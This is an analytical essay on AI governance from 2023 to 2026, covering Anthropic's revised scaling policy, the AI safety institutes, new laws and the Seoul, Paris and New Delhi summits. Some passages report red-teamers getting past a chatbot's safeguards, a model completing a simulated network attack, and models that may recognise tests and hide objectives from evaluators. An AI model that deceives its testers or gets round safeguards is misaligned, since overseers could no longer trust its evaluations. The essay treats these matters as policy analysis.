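The company had also loosened the policy that spring. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model, but in March 2025 it dropped this kind of promise. In May, the month it activated level 3, it stopped requiring the level's security to protect the model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone making a weapon was more likely to get round a public model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen model, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change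 shows that a company can lower a requirement just as it has to meet it, as critics had feared in 2023.

By early 2026 the next set of thresholds was close. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do AI research well enough to cross one of them, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

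Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until the 2026 version replaced it, describes the original promise as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns most of the equivalent safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

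| | First policy, September 2023 | Third policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to stop | Whenever the safeguards for the next level are missing | Only in certain competitive situations |
| Testing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | No fixed test interval; a report on risks every three to six months |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | None stated |
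| Safeguards | Specific requirements for each level | Published goals for the company, and a recommendation that every developer argue convincingly that its models are safe |
| Outside review | None required | Required if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined in February as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument convincingly, and Anthropic would wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

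This leaves out a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic expected when it revised the policy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will rarely have the clear lead that the first promise depends on.

### Anthropic's reasons

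*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. This is the usual objection to pausing alone, that careless rivals would carry on and set the pace. Anthropic adds that careful developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026), in its announcement, gives three more specific reasons:

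- **The tests were inconclusive.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low. But this did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and better models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Governments had not followed.** Anthropic had hoped that a company crossing a threshold would persuade others to act. Instead, American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
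- **The later safeguards might be out of reach.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The second and third of these reasons explain why Anthropic could not make the world safe by itself, but not why it should continue when it cannot make its own models safe. The case for continuing also depends on the claim that the world would be worse off if Anthropic alone stopped, and Anthropic itself says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

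Karnofsky, who led the revision, is franker about the pressures inside the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, with major drawbacks and little visible benefit to the public. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. A harsher penalty for an alarming result makes a company less willing to find one. Removing the penalty may make the reports more honest, but having someone else run the tests would also do so.

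He also denies that a substantial voluntary pause was ever a core goal. He says the aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks the old policy partly achieved the first aim, because many departments at Anthropic worked together to stop people from tricking its models into helping with weapons. He believes the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and the new policy replaces the threat of a halt with public goals of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was for the company to find ways round its own weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met this goal in October 2026, before the January 2027 deadline. The work is useful, but missing the target would not have stopped a training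 run.

OpenAI made an exception for competition before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The replies of its critics

Many who replied on LessWrong thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One wrote that its employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Others argued that a policy is not a commitment if the company can change it whenever it likes. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but he had always expected large revisions, and he asked who had promised what to whom.

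He also pointed out that METR had recommended an escape clause in 2023. It would have let a developer continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing them, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy contained a much narrower exception, which applied if a "rogue state" or similar actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and which required consultation with governments. The critics have the stronger argument, because nobody reading that exception in 2023 would have thought ordinary competition was enough to trigger it.

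In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Yudkowsky said that he had never believed in the policy and asked others to learn from having been wrong. A reader of the essay on LessWrong replied by asking where he had called the policy empty in advance. Some critics suggested that money was a motive. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president. These interests are a good reason to want outside judges, though they do not refute the two men's arguments.

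One participant, apparently Hubinger, conceded that the case for scaling policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. A critic argued that the movement should have spent those years asking governments to slow AI directly. Karnofsky disagreed, having seen almost no political appetite for limiting training runs. He thought events had damaged the case for an immediate pause even more than the case for a conditional one. It is hard to say who is right, because most of the people and money had gone into the conditional approach, about 60% by the critic's estimate.

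Anthropic later softened the text, adding in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes slightly further, saying that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside its formal promises. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model until January, according to Mathur, and stopped general releases of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei called the training delay a proactive step that no incident had prompted. A company can evidently pause without having committed to do so, but outsiders cannot rely on it to pause, and the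 same executives can end the pause when they choose.

### What became law

Lawmakers were more willing to require safety frameworks than to require halts. Anthropic's announcement lists three sets of rules that require developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives its promises legal force, including any promise to halt under stated conditions. But the law does not require companies to make such a promise, and it may encourage them to promise less. New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same general approach. Neither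 law lets officials refuse or stop a training run.

Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. If he is right, the promises a state can enforce do not cover the models Anthropic uses to build new ones.

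The European code comes closest to a conditional halt. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties that the AI Act makes compulsory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did at Seoul, but the European Commission can question them, demand information, impose fines, restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal. The Commission has no power over training in California, though a company that lost the European market might abandon a training run.

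None of these laws therefore gives a regulator direct power to halt training. A federal law could do so, but the draft Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 would have overridden parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's systems. According to Mathur, Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Under his proposal, regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable.

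## What the AI safety institutes could and could not do

No law let officials halt training, so governments relied on AI safety institutes to assess how dangerous new models were. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the institutes and similar bodies that seven jurisdictions had set up by the autumn of 2024. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because all three drew on the British preparations for Bletchley and turned out much alike. Each is a government body that employs mainly technical experts, focuses on the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory powers. They do research, help develop standards and cooperate with companies and other governments, with evaluations central to all three activities.

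The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one belongs to NIST. Japan put its institute, founded in February 2024, in an agency of the economy ministry. Neither the British Parliament nor Congress passed a law to create an institute, which made the institutes quick to set up and later easy to rename.

| Body | Known funding in 2024 | Main work |
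|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 | Evaluations, research, international coordination |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024–25 | Evaluations, standards |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Evaluations, standards |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Evaluations |
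| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up in 2022 | Research |
| France's AI Evaluation Center | Unclear | Research, innovation, evaluations |

The institutes differed greatly in what they could do. In May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), while the American institute had about a dozen staff in all. The Japanese institute said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use tests designed elsewhere. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, only the British institute had published substantial results.

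The British institute remained clearly larger than its American counterpart. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had about 100 staff and £360 million in government backing, against about $10 million for the American body that year. The British sum probably covers several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that now have something similar. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* includes Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, and warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Such counts depend on what is included. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues left out China's AI safety network because the Chinese government seemed to have little to do with it.

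Araujo and colleagues credit the lack of regulatory powers with keeping the institutes small and quick and sparing them much political conflict. They also think that being part of government helped the institutes obtain models, since a company that refused might face stronger enforcement. This pressure only works while companies believe a law is likely.

### How the testers work

The institutes rely on developers to share models that are not yet public. Testers usually get access through an application programming interface, which lets them send prompts and read the replies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) points out that they cannot examine the training data, and according to The New York Times the British researchers are not told how companies train the leading models. Testers therefore have to judge a model mostly by its behaviour. They also test public models, which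 they can do without permission.

*Our First Year*, by the British institute's director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, describes three kinds of test. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to assess a model's abilities quickly. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure whether it improves their performance. Uplift studies are needed to show whether dangerous knowledge detected by a benchmark helps anyone.

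The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act without human help, effects on society, and the strength of a model's safeguards. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. The New York Times reported that by May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It also reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

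The developer sees the results, tries to fix the problems and reports back. British national security agencies also receive some of the results. The public sees less, because the institute keeps much of its research private, and Ilott and Leung say the results often contain sensitive material. They also say that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe.

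### If the result is bad

No first-wave institute can stop a release or impose conditions on it, such as further tests or a particular safeguard. If the testers find something alarming, the developer decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

Within months of the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were asking the British institute how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a Verge Today article relaying a Financial Times report.

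The EU's AI Office is different because it is also a regulator. It belongs to the European Commission, which can take a model off the European market. Araujo and colleagues consider it related to the institutes but not part of the first wave.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, compares the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own drugs and no regulator can refuse approval. It concludes that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". This goes too far, because developers do repair weaknesses that the testers show them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But companies have their own reasons to make quick repairs. The drug comparison is much stronger when nobody knows how to fix a danger and the only remedy is a delay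 that the company may not want.

### The promise of early access

At the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". His government later told the UK Parliament that it had welcomed company commitments to allow such testing.

The text published by the UK government is less definite. The companies only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. The text does not require any company to hand over an unreleased model, or specify how long before release the testers should have it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had already promised pre-release access in a separate set of voluntary commitments made before the summit.

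Most companies were slow to give the institute access to their models before release, whatever they had promised. In spring 2024 the Center for AI Safety, citing reporting by Politico, wrote that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. The institute gave a consistent account in May, when it reported "real engagement" from the companies and said it had tested one frontier model before release. Meta's failure to share models was particularly worrying because it released them as open weights, so testing them afterward would be too late.

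Access then improved, and by November 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute to test their most advanced models, according to Ilott and Leung. In *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) reported that the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model, but also saw signs that Britain was moving away from making such access compulsory.

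### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Google had made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier. Google did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. It had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

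Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. A longer version on 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* notes that further reports up to June still did not say whether any government had been involved.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of breaking the commitments it had signed at Seoul and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*, lists what they wanted:

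- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish safety reports on a set timetable for every future release.
- It should name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the British institute. It then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

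PauseAI is right that Google broke its Seoul promise to explain how governments are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks of its models. Google could have kept it with one sentence in April saying that no government had tested the model before its release, but it waited until August. Under the Seoul text, companies should also assess the risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google could argue that its own tests were enough. The late access is harder to call a breach of that text, but it plainly contradicts what Sunak had announced at Bletchley.

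Other developers' safety reporting had similar gaps. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and by the time of the letter xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller of PauseAI told TIME that his group had singled out Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute for joint research, including work on how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to the announcement, the company has worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023. The announcement does not promise testing before release.

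### The new names of 2025

By then both original institutes had changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government added that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, although Sunak had included bias in its work when he announced it.

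In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he wanted the centre to support American innovation. It would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and study dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also oppose foreign rules that the US government considered burdensome.

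The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten such bodies, first met in November 2024 and ran a joint testing exercise. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' technical work and omits the word "safety", which the British and American members had already dropped from their own names.

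Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the renamings were part of a retreat. They accept that each change had its own cause, but think the changes together moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted a different change, asking the British institute to test products as people use them. It also criticised existing evaluations for neglecting the effects on minority groups.

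The second concern has proved better founded in Britain, where the government dropped bias from the institute's work but the testing of extreme dangers continued and grew. The American change had more to do with the institute's purpose, and a body that exists partly to promote the industry may hesitate to publish results that reflect badly on it. Still, The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach in some ways.

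### What a test can add: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared people could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

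The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

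The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

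In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model. It completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck with so few attempts. Completing the second is better evidence of improvement, since no model had done so before.

These results gave governments and companies an independent check on Anthropic's claim that its model was unusually capable. The institute had no model to sell, and it had run the same test on several companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts, which showed that a rival was catching up. But the institute did not decide whether to release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic had already announced that decision when the results came out.

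The May test also supports one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's objections. The institute warned in 2024 that a small change to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version that customers later receive.

### What testers cannot rule out

A test can show that a model has an ability if the model uses it, as Mythos Preview did, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous tendency. Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests of behaviour cannot do this, because a model that hides an objective during a test gives the same answers as a model without one. More prompts or cleverer testers would help only if they made the model reveal the objective. The British institute studies whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

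Seth and Sankarapu propose that companies also let testers look inside their models. They cite an experiment in which researchers measured a model's internal activity and caught 95 to 99% of its deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if one answer in a thousand were deceptive, roughly ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms. Outside testers rarely have the access such methods need. Seth and Sankarapu want companies to add this access to the existing voluntary agreements, but they admit the methods are not yet mature enough to verify the strongest safety claims.

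If an institute's tests find a dangerous ability in a model, that can justify a pause. Finding none is weaker grounds for ending one, particularly if the danger is that the model will deceive its testers.

### Access after September 2026

The British institute's access to models had depended on the companies' goodwill, and in 2026 it came to depend on the US government's too. In September, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico cited two anonymous sources who said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. That month the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1. Five months earlier, the institute had been the only foreign government body allowed to test Mythos Preview.

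On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked to "retain" access, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described the testing as resuming after an American block. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about future tests but said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

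He also said developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he could not compel them to comply. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

British governments had been talking about such powers for two years. During the 2024 election campaign Kyle said he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, and that November Ilott and Leung welcomed a plan to give the institute a basis in law. In February 2025 the government reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the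 lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation.

A law could require companies to give Britain's safety institute access to their models as a condition of doing business in the country, a market of nearly 70 million people, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed. But if Washington asked a company not to share a model, the company might well keep it out of Britain for a while, and the safety institute would still be unable to test it.

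## How the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi changed the agenda

The governments that met at Bletchley in November 2023 promised little beyond further talks. They met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and each host gave the talks a new subject. Ten countries signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and 90 signed in New Delhi, but the possibility of catastrophe, the reason for the first summit, disappeared from the texts.

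| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Inclusive and sustainable AI "for People and the Planet" | Sharing AI's benefits with all humanity |
| Catastrophic risk | Nothing direct; leaders note the companies' safety commitments | Nothing; the main risk named is to the integrity of information | Nothing; the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear |
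| Innovation and access | One paragraph on each | Most of the text | Nearly all of the text |
| Follow-up | A third summit in France | Further events, but no duty to report | "Continued cooperation", with no date or place |
| Signed | Ten countries and the EU | 57 countries, the EU and various organisations | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Notable absences | China | The United States and Britain | Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris |

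### Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity

Rishi Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, hosted the leaders' session by video on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and said that international talks on AI should cover all three.

The leaders continued their work on safety by backing the new safety institutes and agreeing to launch an international network of them, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. Yoon planned a Korean institute too, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. On innovation, the leaders wanted rules that would help human creativity and AI support each other. Inclusivity meant narrowing the gap in access to AI between and within countries. It also meant giving more countries a part in the talks,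 because "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI".

There were good reasons for both additions. A government that expects growth from AI will not stay long in talks that treat it only as a hazard, and a country with no AI companies has little reason to support limits on a technology it has yet to receive. But the goals can conflict, although calling them "inter-related" suggests they advance together. A pause is the clearest case, since it gives up some innovation for safety, and the leaders offered no guidance on what to do in such cases.

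Only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, although it was about inclusion. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign. Ministers from a wider group met the next day, with 19 countries represented, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*.

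The leaders also dropped Bletchley's language about catastrophic harm. The most specific promise about severe risks came from sixteen companies, which pledged in Seoul to halt under stated conditions. The leaders only noted this pledge, and governments left the companies to define what would be too dangerous.

### Paris and the view that fears were exaggerated

The next summit, in France, was far larger. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis describes the summit's new title as a turn from safety to the adoption of AI. President Emmanuel Macron also wanted investment for France, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Before the summit, GovAI wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that it expected safety to remain a core part of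 the programme, in a track called "Trust".

The declaration from the AI Action Summit in Paris, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains little about safety. It lists six priorities, beginning with access to AI. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. Participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not add to them.

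The French organisers seem to have thought that the earlier summits had frightened people unnecessarily. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and criticises the hosts for playing down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. This account comes from critics of the summit, but it fits Macron's description of this as "a time for innovation and acceleration", which Fuelle and Lang (2025) report in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*.

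The French choice of subjects had some merit. Nobody had discussed AI's energy use at the earlier summits, and people were already arguing about AI's effects on work. Whether fears of catastrophe are exaggerated is a separate question that depends on evidence. A large group of scientists had published a report assembling that evidence a week before the summit, but the hosts left it out of the declaration. According to RUSI, they also scheduled no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.

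Macron told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. DW reported that in his closing address he favoured cutting red tape but still wanted regulation so that people could trust AI.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

The American vice president, JD Vance, went much further than his host. In the transcript published as Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that his subject was opportunity, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. He made four points:

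- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for countries adopting AI.
- Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
- The administration would keep AI's growth "pro-worker", so that it created jobs.

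He also rejected the idea behind a pause, arguing that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The concern about established companies is a fair objection to costly licensing, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. It is a poor objection to a pause at the frontier, which would stop the leaders and let their smaller rivals catch up, as critics of the 2023 open letter had complained.

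Vance allowed for international rules, provided that they fostered AI rather than strangling it. But he cited the EU's laws on online content and privacy as examples of burdens already on American companies, and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* introduces the speech with his remark that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

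Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. China did. The published list has 57 countries on it, if one ignores a second entry for Estonia, while press reports gave about 60. Several other governments that had taken part in the Bletchley process also stayed out, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

Law Gazette reported that the Americans declined to give their reasons. CSIS heard that they disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The speech makes this plausible, but no American official confirmed it. Last-minute changes are unlikely to have been the reason, because the Council of the European Union had sent its delegations the text "to be adopted" three days before the summit opened.

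The British gave the opposite reason, that the text did too little. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States.

Observers disagreed about how to interpret Britain's refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute could not easily see what exactly in the text the government disagreed with. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought Britain was risking its credibility on safe AI. The first RUSI commentary described the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend what it had begun at Bletchley. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

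Britain's official explanation for not signing the Paris declaration is consistent with the text, which does not cover national security. But Britain had signed the Seoul Declaration nine months earlier, though it did not cover national security either and offered no more practical clarity. Between the two summits, Keir Starmer's Labour government had replaced Sunak's Conservatives. The new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after Paris, which suggests that its concern about national security was sincere. It was also reportedly delaying its own AI law to stay close to the Trump administration, and that motive may also have influenced its decision in Paris.

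People most concerned about frontier risks were unhappy with the result. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for the summits to end so governments could focus on the United Nations and other existing bodies.

### What "impact" meant in New Delhi

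India, which had co-hosted the Paris summit, called its own the AI Impact Summit. The hosts asked what AI does for people and who gets it. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "democratising" AI resources so that services and technology "can reach everyone in society", according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), begins with a Sanskrit principle that it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It has seven headings: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient systems. Most of the headings come with a project, such as a charter to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. A collection of successful uses of AI would let one region copy what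 worked in another, and a network of scientific institutions would pool their research capacity.

For a country with few chips, patchy internet and no AI company of its own, being left out may well be the most likely harm from AI in the next few years. Talks about frontier AI don't address that harm. A pause might even make it worse if it kept ownership of the best models with a handful of American and Chinese companies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many people hoped the summit would help middle-sized powers gain a say in AI and a share of its benefits.

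This concern is compatible with taking safety seriously. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford professor of technology and development, had already asked the British institute to consider what safe AI would mean in low-income countries. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that differences in development, priorities and the capacity to govern AI are themselves obstacles to cooperation on its risks. If they are right, countries that want others to accept limits on AI will have to offer them access to it.

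More countries signed the New Delhi declaration than the Paris one. Of the 90 countries on India's list, 40 had not signed in Paris. They included the United States and Britain, and most of the others were developing countries, such as Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia, Mozambique and Nepal. Russia and Iran also signed. The list has grown slightly since the summit closed, when officials counted 86 countries and two organisations.

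The weakness of the New Delhi position is that poor countries would also suffer in a catastrophe, and they have even less influence over the companies that might cause one. They outnumbered the countries that build frontier models at the summit, so it was a good place to ask for more influence. The signatories came closest to doing so when they called it important to deepen understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures".

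The declaration also does little for access, its main aim. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the projects, and the text contains no promise of chips or money. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The New Delhi text commits its signatories to little, which may explain how India obtained the American signature that France had not. The Paris text included human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and a global reflection on governance. The New Delhi text has none of these and promises to respect national sovereignty. It is closer to what Vance had asked for, although many signatories who presumably wanted something quite different could also accept it.

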